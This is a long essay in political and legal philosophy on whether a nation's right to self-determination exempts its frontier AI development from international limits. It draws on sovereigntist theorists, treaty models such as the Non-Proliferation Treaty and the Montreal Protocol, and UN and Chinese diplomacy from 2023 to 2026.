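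Even if it is sound, the argument from trust counts only against a world electorate. Miller accepts that states can negotiate legitimate international rules that no voters control directly. As Song reports, he also suggested in 2009 that foreigners whom a government is liable to coerce might send representatives to address its legislature before it acts. On AI, this kind of consultation could mean a Barbadian delegation speaking to the US Congress before a vote on testing rules.

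### Protection without a vote

None of these views lets a people do as it likes to others. Stilz, the most explicit, says that a self-governing people may not make decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights, and that somebody must regulate any decisions that would. She would prefer the regulators to be international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with guaranteed representation for non-Western states. She adds that securing basic justice for others is the *only* ground on which anyone may force a self-determining people to submit to global institutions.

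On the liberal view, foreigners may not vote on whether Americans develop frontier AI, what they use it for, or how they share the profits at home. But if that development seriously endangers people abroad, an international body may impose safety limits on it. Americans could not object that the limits violated their self-determination, because that right does not include putting others in such danger.

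Governments that cite self-determination tend to use only half of this argument. Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" to control AI and Kratsios's warning against new global structures were objections to international regulators as much as to giving outsiders a vote. Stilz's chapter supports their case against a world parliament, but it supports their case against an international safety regulator only if they can show that the danger to outsiders is slight. She supplies one version of the defence's fifth premise, that outsiders need no vote because they are adequately protected by other means, but this is true only where that protection exists.

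### Paying for one's own decisions

For Miller, self-government also brings a bill. A people that makes its own decisions is responsible for their results, including the costs that fall on others. As Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, summarises the theory, nations answer for both the benefits and the harms of what they collectively decide, and may have duties to help nations in need even when they did not cause the need. (Brooks disputes Miller's further view that only nations can discharge such duties.)

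Climate change shows how this might work. *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller, 2009) divides the burden of limiting global warming in two stages. States first take on required cuts in emissions, because they can coordinate their citizens' behaviour on a large enough scale. Each state then divides its share at home. An equivalent for AI would make the United States answerable abroad for damage caused by American systems, and let Americans settle how much the companies, their insurers and the taxpayer should each pay.

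Miller's model of a mob that damages property suggests why a whole people might be liable for what a few engineers did, even though this may seem unfair. Nobody can say how much damage each rioter did, but the victims should not have to wait for an answer, so the rioters are liable together and can work out their shares later. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, objects that nations are too large and varied for this model. The bigger the group, the vaguer the attitude its members supposedly share, until it is too vague to have caused anything.

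A defender of self-determination should be wary of welcoming that objection. If Americans are too diverse to be responsible for what their AI companies do, it is harder to defend the third premise, that the companies' decisions are the American people's own. Anyone who says these decisions belong to the people must also accept that the people are liable for them. That liability is worth having, at least for accidents that the victims would survive, because a people that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

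### Who judges the limits

Suppose everyone agrees that a people may develop AI only within limits that keep outsiders reasonably safe. Outsiders have still gained very little if the developing country both sets those limits and judges whether it has kept to them, because a government racing a rival could approve almost anything.

Margalit and Raz faced this objection in 1990, since the right they defended makes a group the judge in its own cause. They admitted that an impartial tribunal would be "a far superior solution". They let the group decide only because no reliable international machinery existed to enforce a ruling, and they still wanted international bodies to make sure that groups observed the limits of the right.

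Margalit and Raz's reasons do not carry over well to AI. They argued that members of a group are the best judges of whether it can prosper without independence, which is plausible. But Americans are in no better position than anyone else to judge whether an American system endangers Kenyans. They also had in mind groups that others often persecute or neglect. Since no court could protect such a group, it made sense to let it protect itself. With frontier AI, the lack of a court leaves outsiders exposed, so the same reasoning favours the outsiders.

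A liberal defender of self-determination can best meet the objection by splitting the authority. The people would decide everything within the limits, and an independent body would decide where the limits lie and whether a developer has crossed them. Outsiders could bring cases, submit evidence and appeal, but they could not vote on the project. The body could not stop it merely because foreigners dislike American technology or want a share of the profits. This arrangement is close to the commission that Stilz proposed for Peru and Bolivia.

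This answer works less well for AI than for pollution. A commission can measure the sulphur in Bolivian air and compare it with a medical standard, but it has no way to measure the chance that a future AI system will escape control. The regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty people should live with, which is partly a political judgement, and whoever appointed them would influence it. If non-Western states had guaranteed seats, as Stilz suggests, outsiders would have a small say. A defender of self-determination can accept this as long as the people in those seats have a duty to judge danger impartially, much as a judge's nationality does not make a court ruling a foreign vote.

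The more serious difficulty is that Stilz's instrumental case against a world vote relies on a comparison with a court or regulator. She doubted that a vote would produce fairer results than such a body, but none exists, and the American government opposes creating one. As long as the only alternative is for the country developing AI to judge itself, the comparison is much closer, and a foreign veto over the most dangerous projects, though crude, might protect outsiders better. A government that wants to use her argument against such a veto therefore has a strong reason to help build the regulator.

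## The sovereigntist case against binding international limits

Stilz would let an international body limit what a people builds when the work seriously endangers others, but most new sovereigntists would not. New sovereigntists hold that binding international rules lack democratic authority over a self-governing people, because the citizens who must obey the rules did not make them and cannot vote out the officials who did. Someone can hold this view without expecting the international body to set bad limits.

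The American legal scholar Peter Spiro named the school in order to criticise it. In *The New Sovereigntists*, Spiro (2000) pointed out that the United States had joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the World Trade Organization but rejected international regimes on arms control, the environment, war crimes and human rights. *Global Lawfare*, in The Wilson Quarterly, noted that the United States and Somalia were then the only countries that had not ratified the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child. Spiro found three arguments in the school's writing: that international rules are vague and intrude on domestic affairs, that nobody can hold their makers to account, and that the United States has the power, the right and even a constitutional duty to stay out of international regimes.

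### Laws that citizens can repeal

Jed Rubenfeld, a law professor at Yale, worked out a theory behind the complaint about accountability. His *Unilateralism and Constitutionalism* (2004) describes two ideas of where a constitution gets its authority. Under "democratic constitutionalism", it binds a people because they gave it to themselves in a special act of lawmaking. Under "international constitutionalism", it binds them because it expresses universal rights, which no majority may override. Rubenfeld finds both ideas in 1789, when France declared the rights of man and the American Congress proposed a Bill of Rights that did not even bind the states, so a state could keep an official church if its people wanted one.

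The choice between these ideas affects who should interpret the law. A panel of foreign experts may interpret rights as well as anyone if those rights are universal, but if a constitution is a people's own law, its judges need ties to that people. Rubenfeld counts political fights over judicial appointments as one such tie. He thinks Europeans embraced the universal idea after 1945 because they had seen what popular nationalism could do. The contrast is a little too simple, and he makes an exception in his notes for Britain, where judges still cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

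Rubenfeld's case against treaties depends mainly on repeal. In a democracy, a legislature can normally undo what an earlier one did. Constitutions are an exception, which is why adopting one calls for unusually wide participation. Treaties can be treated as equally protected from repeal, even though making them involves less participation than passing an ordinary law. Diplomats often draft them in secret, legislators must accept or reject the text as a whole, and the US House of Representatives has no vote on ratification. Rubenfeld therefore doesn't think ratification by elected governments is enough. Elected governments ratified the treaties that created the European Union, and he still thinks it has a democratic deficit.

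American law reduces the problem by letting a later act of Congress override a treaty, but this can harm foreigners. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that barred Chinese residents of the United States from returning after a trip abroad, although a treaty had promised that they could. China's minister in Washington protested that he had not expected to learn that a government could release itself from a treaty without consulting the other party. The rule left Congress free to respond to voters, but the Chinese residents harmed by the statute had no vote. Outsiders relying on an American promise about AI would be in much the same position.

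### Sovereignty and force

In *Law without Nations?* (2005), the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin argues that constitutional government requires sovereign states. A state can enforce laws on citizens who dislike them because those citizens accept its authority to settle their disputes, and Rabkin sees no comparable agreement among nations. In *The Need for Nations*, a review of the book in The New Republic, the philosopher Thomas Nagel writes that Rabkin would rather leave the most divisive international questions without any law than put them under law that lacks this foundation.

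Rabkin (2005), in *Recalling the Case for Sovereignty*, adds that nations judge the same danger differently. Sweden and Switzerland were as aware of the Soviet threat as NATO's members, but hoped to stay out of any war. The United States once proposed international control of all nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union built its own instead. Rabkin concludes that calling something a common threat will not make nations agree about it, and that the people most exposed to a danger will care about it more than outsiders do.

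That last point also counts against the defence of AI development. If foreigners cannot be trusted to care enough about American security, then Barbados cannot trust Americans to care enough about its own. Rabkin expects a threatened nation to look after itself, but Barbados could not protect itself from a foreign AI system that escapes control. He also compares sovereignty to property, because clear boundaries let each owner decide without a fight. But that comparison supports a nation's freedom to act only when the effects stay within its borders.

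### Just limits and lawful limits

Stilz holds that an outside body does not reduce a people's self-determination by enforcing just limits. Rubenfeld disagrees, because he thinks even a just limit can reduce a people's self-government if foreigners impose it. He wants democratic peoples to be free "to go to hell in their own way".

The phrase suits his main examples, which include the death penalty, official churches, free speech and laws on veils, because they all concern how a people treats its own members. A runaway AI system, by contrast, might also harm people in other countries. Rubenfeld does extend his argument to environmental rules, but he also grants that democracy "is not the only value in the world" and that international law may be worth supporting even when it is undemocratic. He asks for candour about the loss of self-government. On that reading, this loss is a reason against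 international limits on AI, but a large enough danger could outweigh it.

Rubenfeld's argument is of little use to China. He says his case against international governance does not apply to brutal dictatorships, or to states with no pretence to democracy, because they have no popular self-government for a treaty to diminish. Rabkin's reasoning extends further, since he values any reliable state above anarchy, but much of it still depends on a legislature that answers to voters. A Chinese official who wanted to refuse international limits would have to rely on the older claim that states are legally independent.

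### What American officials have argued

Kratsios applied the sovereigntist argument to AI at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of the technology and appealed instead to "the independence and sovereignty of nations".

Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" in his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he said the people now warning that AI would kill everyone had earlier predicted death from global warming within 12 years. He also refused to "stifle growth" of something he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution and, according to Xinhua, promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. On 19 November,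 he told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management, and he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

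Only the argument about authority is a claim of self-determination. It would apply even if the limits cost nothing and China obeyed them.

The argument about growth counts against strict limits no matter who sets them. An act of Congress would slow a company just as much as a treaty with the same wording. Someone who cared only about growth might welcome an international body that stopped governments from regulating AI. In 2004 Rubenfeld noticed this pattern in American politics, where the right denounced international courts but liked trade tribunals, and the left did the reverse.

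The argument about China is an objection to limits that bind only one side, so a treaty that bound both countries and let each verify the other's compliance would largely resolve it. Rubenfeld himself approves of narrow treaties for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would gain from mutual restraint but neither will hold back alone. If AI development is a race of this kind, that is a reason to negotiate. The comparison with climate warnings is used to dispute how large the danger is, but it leaves open who should decide about it.

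Rubenfeld also warned against "double unilateralism", in which the White House acts without foreign consent abroad and bypasses Congress and the courts at home. One of his examples was George W. Bush's announcement in 2001, without asking Congress, that the United States would leave a missile treaty with Russia. Under his theory, a president who tells the United Nations that Americans will decide about AI for themselves must give them a real chance to decide, through Congress as well as the Department of Justice.

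### Can outside rules make a country more democratic?

Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), deny that international rules always take power from the people. Democracies already let courts and other unelected bodies check majorities, because self-government involves more than winning votes. International institutions, they argue, can likewise help a democracy resist special interests, protect minorities and debate with better information. They accept that such institutions can also be remote and elitist, so they would judge each one by its overall effect.

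A tariff may benefit a few producers greatly and cost every shopper a little, so the producers lobby hard and the shoppers hardly notice. A trade agreement is meant to make it harder for the producers to get their way. AI safety is similar, because the gains from weak limits go largely to a few companies while the risk is spread over everyone. Rabkin's argument is vulnerable on this point. Georg Vanberg, reviewing his book for the Independent Institute, sympathized with its concerns but found an "almost mystical faith" in national legislatures, which elites and special interests can also capture.

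The reply still needs a reason to think that an international body would resist capture better than a national government, since a company that can afford lobbyists in Washington can also afford them in Geneva. Not all special interests want weak rules, either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would use a central regulator to hold back AI that competes with them.

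Michael Goodhart and Stacy Bondanella Taninchev, in *The New Sovereigntist Challenge for Global Governance* (2011), think defenders of international institutions need a more radical answer. Sovereigntists ask who authorised a rule, and pointing to its good effects does not answer them. Goodhart and Taninchev propose separating democracy from sovereignty, so that international governance could be democratic without any one people having final authority. This meets the sovereigntist challenge directly, but anyone who thinks Americans have a special claim to make American law will think it avoids the question.

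### Three ways to limit frontier AI

Suppose several governments agree that no company may train an AI system above a certain capability level until independent testers have examined it. How much self-government each people gives up depends on how the agreement works.

**A treaty with a right to withdraw.** In the simplest design, national legislatures ratify the rule, each government enforces it at home, and any country may leave after a year's notice. Rubenfeld compares such treaties to buying a car in instalments, which puts the buyer under an obligation but leaves him as independent as before. He wants them to be narrow and to create no international body that supervises American policy or interprets American law. Rabkin should have no objection in principle either, since he holds that a government can repudiate a treaty it has made. To address Rubenfeld's worry about the House of Representatives,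 both chambers could vote on joining and on leaving.

So the sovereigntist objection does not rule out every binding limit on AI, and officials who reject all such limits need another argument. But the right to withdraw, which makes this treaty acceptable to sovereigntists, also makes it weak protection for outsiders. A country could give notice just as its companies approached the forbidden level. The treaty would also do little about special interests, because a lobby strong enough to block limits at home might be strong enough to force a withdrawal.

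AI changes quickly, so a treaty that sets a limit on AI capability may soon be out of date. Governments could therefore let an international agency lower the limit without asking them again. In Rubenfeld's comparison, this is closer to marrying the car dealer and then agreeing that a special international court will settle every family dispute. Rabkin likewise questions whether states can give an international body "exclusive and final authority" to decide when their obligations apply.

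Nagel, who agrees with much of Rabkin's book, asks why a treaty could not delegate authority in this way if every member remained free to leave. Rubenfeld's partial answer is that people who sell themselves into slavery voluntarily are still slaves afterwards. But slaves are not free to leave, as the members of such a treaty would be. Even the European Union, Rubenfeld's model of an international marriage, let Britain leave in 2020. The comparison with slavery fits only if leaving would be so damaging that no government would dare to do it.

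The United States has already accepted something fairly close to this design in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and which the Senate approved by 83 votes to none. Member states can speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and if they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can bind the rest. Because the member states themselves vote, this arrangement is easier to defend than an agency of officials. An AI agency could come closer to it if each stricter limit took effect only after, say, 90 days, and any national legislature could reject the limit for its own country in that time. Elected representatives would then make the final decision, though outsiders would again depend on their restraint.

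Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik's standard is more favourable to the agency, which could improve a country's decisions if its officials understood the technology better than legislators did, published their reasons and kept to a narrow task. Goodhart and Taninchev's approach could even allow an agency whose decisions countries had no right to reject, provided that the people living under those decisions had other effective ways to challenge them. A sovereigntist would not accept such an agency.

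Foreign inspectors could check what an American AI company was training and report what they found without making any rules, even though their presence may look like the most intrusive design. Governments would decide how to respond. Rabkin separates inspection from response in his account of Iraq. After the 1991 war, Saddam Hussein's government had to let international inspectors verify that it had dismantled its weapons programmes. Rabkin notes that even the UN's inspectors agreed in 2002 and 2003 that it had not met its duty to prove this, but he denies that the Security Council alone could decide what should follow.

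The United States already admits international inspectors to private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997 on the condition that inspectors obtain a warrant if the owner refuses entry. AI laboratories would raise harder secrecy problems, because an inspector who learns how a system works could take that knowledge to a rival. This risk is a good reason to choose inspectors carefully and limit what they may copy, but it has little to do with democratic authority. Inspections might even strengthen self-government, since voters and legislators cannot make an informed choice about work that companies keep hidden.

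Rubenfeld's objection would apply again if the inspectors could order a laboratory to stop, because they would then be supervising American policy and applying the law, just as the agency would.

### An exception for catastrophe

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher who went on to advise the White House on AI, is sceptical of global governance but accepts that a country's right to choose has limits. He writes in his paper on private governance that each country may choose how to use AI "within exceptionally wide bounds limited only by truly catastrophic or existential harms". This exception covers the cases that worry Norway and Finland most, but leaves out most of what Mottley had in mind, such as changes to other countries' economies.

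Once sovereigntists accept the exception, they can no longer defend a catastrophic project merely by saying that a people chose it. The dispute is then over who decides that a project is dangerous enough to limit, and who enforces the limit. Sovereigntists have a fair worry that an international body able to act on a bare possibility of catastrophe would control the whole industry, since almost any powerful new system might contribute to one. They could reasonably insist on a high threshold, published evidence and a narrow mandate, but not that the country developing the system should be the one to judge whether it is too dangerous.

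Ball doubts that anyone could police the limit without a global surveillance system over all uses of AI. This is a serious objection to controlling what people do with AI once it is widely available, but a much weaker one to limits on building the most capable systems. Enforcing those limits means watching developers rather than every user, and Ball himself writes that few companies work at the frontier, which makes their work relatively easy for regulators to see.

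Ball proposes a domestic alternative, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their systems, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A company whose own system escaped and defrauded people would still be liable. Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments can, so the same auditor might eventually serve several countries. Voters could not remove these auditors, any more than they could remove an international inspector. The arrangement is democratic only because an elected government can withdraw an auditor's licence. A national legislature's right to reject an international agency's decisions would serve the same purpose.

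Rubenfeld's own idea of self-government is another reason to accept limits on the most dangerous work. He values a people's ability to govern itself *over time*, so it matters to him that each legislature can undo what an earlier one did. If developers permanently lost control of an AI system, no later Congress could undo the decision to let them build it.

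## The right to develop AI in state diplomacy, 2023–2026

Rubenfeld's case against international limits applies only to peoples who can vote their lawmakers out. Since 2023, Chinese diplomats have promoted a right to develop AI that any state can claim, whatever its form of government. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published that October, that all countries, whatever their size, strength or "social system", should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The ministry opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy for sanctions and export controls such as the American limits on advanced chips. Yet it also wanted AI to stay under human control and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern the technology.

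### From equal rights to equal opportunities

China's Permanent Mission to the UN circulated the initiative as an annex to a letter, which put it on record but committed no other country to it. A text needed softer wording to win the General Assembly's agreement.

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. It had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the resolution. Under the draft archived as AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), member states would promote safe AI while following their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". They also encouraged one another to test systems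 before deployment. The resolution therefore let each government choose its own approach, but recommended some of what that approach should include.

China led the next resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which passed on 1 July. It replaced "equal rights" with "equal opportunities", a phrase that appears only in the preamble. A right to develop AI would oblige other countries not to obstruct it, whereas an equal opportunity is closer to a shared aim. The preamble also says that states should respect intellectual property, and the resolution encourages transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can always refuse. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that the text had over 140 sponsors and American support. China's ambassador,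 Fu Cong, praised the American role but then attacked a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, so he evidently did not think the resolution had settled whether countries may obstruct each other's AI development.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology. During the negotiations one delegation had asked to make digital sovereignty a leading principle, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, but the final text's thirteen principles do not include it. Member states settled for "respecting national policies and priorities". They also listed "the right to development" among the human rights that digital technology should advance, and recognised a need for the "full and equal representation of all countries" in governing AI.

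The Compact also promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. Their annual report summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year as "a platform to discuss" cooperation. Neither may deal with military AI. The closest the design comes to making rules is at the second Dialogue, which Jahangir and Hendrix list for New York in May 2027, where the co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priorities.

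### Sovereignty returns to the texts

Outside the General Assembly, governments used the word "sovereignty" more freely. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of a Shanghai conference that July, listed "respecting national sovereignty" among its principles and backed the UN panel and Dialogue. The same month, leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, wrote that global AI governance must "respect sovereignty" and operate under national rules. They also supported every country's right to build research capacity and "foster technological autonomy", as quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*.

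The language of national sovereignty reached a much wider group in February 2026, when 88 countries endorsed a declaration at India's AI summit in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the United States, China and the United Kingdom among them. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the signatories promise to work towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". They also call affordable AI resources critical to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI". Because both leading AI powers endorsed it, the declaration is probably the broadest agreement that sovereignty should be part of discussions about AI, though it does not settle what sovereignty permits.

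*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2026, asserts that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" of developing digital technology, including AI. It also says that countries may choose which AI products to use and that nobody should force them to take sides. In announcing the paper, the ministry called respect for digital sovereignty an "important principle" that follows the older principle of cyber sovereignty.

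None of these texts binds a state to respect a right to develop AI. The initiative and the position paper are one government's proposals. The Assembly can set up UN bodies, but on matters like this it can only make recommendations to member states. In a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration, published by the Council of the EU, governments hoped only for "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

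The agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July comes closest to an exception. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that it creates the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil and Cuba among the founders, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam, Iran and others signed two weeks later. A treaty can bind the states that join it, but China's ministry describes this one as setting up a body for cooperation, and a duty to cooperate through WAICO would give Pakistan no legal claim against the United States.

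### Catching up, refusing to slow down, and owning

Governments use the same words, "right", "development" and "sovereignty", for claims with different targets.

China, India and Pakistan mostly claim a right to catch up in AI, against any foreign state that withholds the means. At the Security Council on 23 September 2026, China's Fu Cong condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides and help a few powers monopolise technology (National Business Daily, *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* ["China stresses that AI development should not be politicised"], 2026). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, linked each nation's right with developing "its own models". Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

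The claimed right to develop AI has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, other states must not sabotage a country's AI programme or bully third countries into boycotting it. This follows fairly directly from self-determination. In the strong form, other states must also sell the country chips and share what they know. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, came close to demanding this when he called for technology transfer and affordable access. The strong form needs an argument from fairness. Self-determination alone can't support it, because a country does not rule another by declining to sell it something.

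Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." If he meant that foreigners should not write Nigeria's AI laws, he was making an ordinary claim of self-government. But Nigeria's technological future also depends on what American and Chinese companies build, and a slowdown in California could delay medical or farming tools that Nigerians want. If he was objecting to that kind of delay, Nigeria is itself an outsider asking another people to take its interests into account. It cannot then tell Barbados that outsiders have no legitimate interest in a foreign laboratory's pace. Both countries have such an interest, though Nigeria wants the laboratory to work faster and Barbados wants it to slow down.

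A right to own one's AI systems is a separate claim. A government that rents a foreign model depends on a foreign company and on that company's government. *主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a study of "sovereign AI" in developing countries, cites Brazil and Indonesia as countries where state-led programmes have helped with technological autonomy and security. China's diplomats sometimes claim a narrower right. At the first UN Dialogue, Ambassador Jia Guide defined digital sovereignty as the right to "independently choose AI products" without coercion (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). A country could have that right while buying all its AI systems from China, so the definition suits China as an exporter.

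### Innovation sovereignty

The American response was innovation sovereignty. Helberg (2026) makes the economic case for it in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He borrows a Silicon Valley argument that a firm copying an existing product enters a crowded market and earns almost nothing, while a firm that invents something new has the market to itself. He therefore expects that if forty governments each build a national model, they will end up with forty small copies of last year's technology. He thinks countries should instead specialise and trade with partners they trust.

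His main example is 5G. The United States had no national champion to make the core equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run on it. The coalition he promotes, Pax Silica, would similarly draw on one member's minerals, another's computing power and a third's engineers. IANS reported that more than 20 countries backed a related American declaration on AI, and that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed global AI governance through the UN or WAICO as a "myth".

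Helberg's warning about duplication makes economic sense, particularly for small countries, but it is less persuasive about sovereignty. A country might pay for an inferior model of its own for the same reason it keeps an army when it could rent one more cheaply. Relying on a trusted partner works only if that partner keeps supplying the models. On 12 June, eleven days before Helberg's essay appeared, the US government moved to block people living outside the country from Anthropic's most advanced models. The company then suspended access worldwide, as Tao and Sun (2026) note, citing Reuters, in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, published in China's state-run Global Times. European lawmakers responded with louder calls for digital independence.

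Helberg also treats digital sovereignty as an achievement rather than a right. He considers a people digitally sovereign if it can contribute to new breakthroughs, which most peoples cannot yet do. Self-determination in the UN Charter does not depend on such an ability, and colonial peoples claimed it before they had industries.

### Older rights to develop

Much of the diplomats' vocabulary comes from the decades after decolonisation, when new states found that foreign companies still owned their mines and oilfields. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. Under the declaration, a state could nationalise a foreign mine if it paid "appropriate compensation".

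The principle applies better to the minerals used in AI than to AI itself. At the General Assembly in 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, similarly linked minerals to an African role in setting rules. Sovereignty over cobalt gives the Congo something to bargain with. But engineers make AI models, often from the writing of people all over the world, so a country has a weaker claim to exclusive control over its models than over the minerals in its soil.

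The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development is closer to what China and India mean. The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions, and only the United States voted against it. It describes development as an inalienable human right that entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in development and enjoy it. States have a right and a duty to make development policies, but these must aim at the well-being of their whole population and a fair distribution of the benefits. So a government that invokes the right is claiming it for its people, and owes them a share of the benefits of AI. Like self-determination, the right belongs to all peoples, so it doesn't entitle any of them to wreck another's development.

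Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding and is the best precedent for a right to a dangerous technology. It preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that they comply with Articles I and II, under which states without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept international inspections. In return, Article IV promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, and Article VI commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

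A government that cites the right can hardly leave out its conditions. Iran has long argued that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a reactor or, at higher concentrations, material for a bomb. In 2006, after inspectors reported that they could not rule out undeclared activities, the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. The treaty calls the right inalienable, but it does not make each state the sole judge of how it uses that right.

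The states that claim a right to develop AI have so far agreed to no comparable duties. Copying the nuclear bargain would also be hard. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but the same AI model may help a programmer repair software and help a criminal break into it. A peaceful purpose is also less reassuring with AI, because developers could lose control of a system built for office work.

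The treaty also raises a problem of fairness. India never joined because it objected to a deal that let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. Pakistan never joined either. When Dar warned of gatekeeping in AI, he was worried about a similar rule, under which those who developed the technology first would keep it and stop others from developing it.

### The same right for a follower and a leader

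What the right to develop protects depends heavily on how far a country is behind the frontier. Suppose Pakistan trains a model as capable as one an American company released two years earlier. The world has already lived with such systems, so the extra danger to outsiders is probably modest, while the gain to Pakistan may be large. Blocking the project would keep a poorer people dependent in order to reduce risk only slightly.

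For a country that already leads in AI, such as the United States, a right to develop it would protect work on capabilities that nobody has yet tested, where the possible harm to outsiders is greatest and hardest to estimate. Arguments from poverty and exclusion make the right attractive when Bangladesh or the Congo claims it, but they don't support a claim by the United States, which is already ahead and which nobody is holding back.

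China's position is awkward because it presents itself as a follower in AI when it is close to the frontier. Zhang and Chen call China a natural member of the Global South. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, agree that the United States still leads in frontier capabilities, but point out that cheap Chinese models are spreading rapidly. Fu's complaint about exclusion may still be fair when it comes to chips. But that does not mean a Chinese frontier system would be any safer for Kenyans than an American one, and outsiders have the same reason to ask for limits on both.

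A country's rank in AI capability isn't a perfect guide to danger. A system that is no more capable than older ones can still add danger if its developer releases it without safeguards, and a system that can help design a pathogen may be more dangerous when ten countries have it than when two do. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what a system can do and how well its developer controls it, not on whether the country calls itself developing.

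Such a rule could also answer Dar. If governments capped AI capability for everyone, the leaders would have to stop at the cap while others kept advancing towards it, so the gap would shrink. Gatekeeping happens when the limit is on who may have chips or knowledge, or when the leaders exempt themselves. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by giving developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. A grace period for AI would be safe only for systems well below the dangerous level, but up to that level it would put little burden on outsiders.

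### A voice in other countries' rules

Many of the governments that invoke sovereignty also want to help make global rules. Lamola said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules". Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI. China's position paper states that no country should "unilaterally impose rules on others", but also that countries should set up global standards for testing the risks of large AI models.

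A state can consistently reject rules that another state imposes unilaterally and propose rules that all states agree on, provided it will obey those rules itself. China's 2023 AI governance initiative called for decisions by consensus, which would let every state keep out of any rule it disliked. But consensus favours whoever is building AI, because if one government blocks a testing standard, no standard applies and laboratories carry on developing it.

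Wong and Fedasiuk doubt that the offer is as neutral as it sounds, because global standards that resembled China's would make it easier for Chinese companies to export and more expensive for American ones to compete. They mention a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that checks, among other things, how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty. They want Washington to join the negotiations so that it can argue over what goes into a global test, and the Chinese benchmark is a good reason to do so. It is a weak argument against having any test, because a benchmark for bioweapons risk need not include a question about Taiwan.

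The consistency problem is more serious when a government wants influence over other countries' AI but rejects outside influence over its own. If it wants foreign inspectors in California, it should expect them in Hangzhou too. Fu called AI the common wealth of all humanity. That would apply to Chinese models as well as American ones, and it is hard to reconcile with the export controls on AI technology that China drafted a few weeks later.

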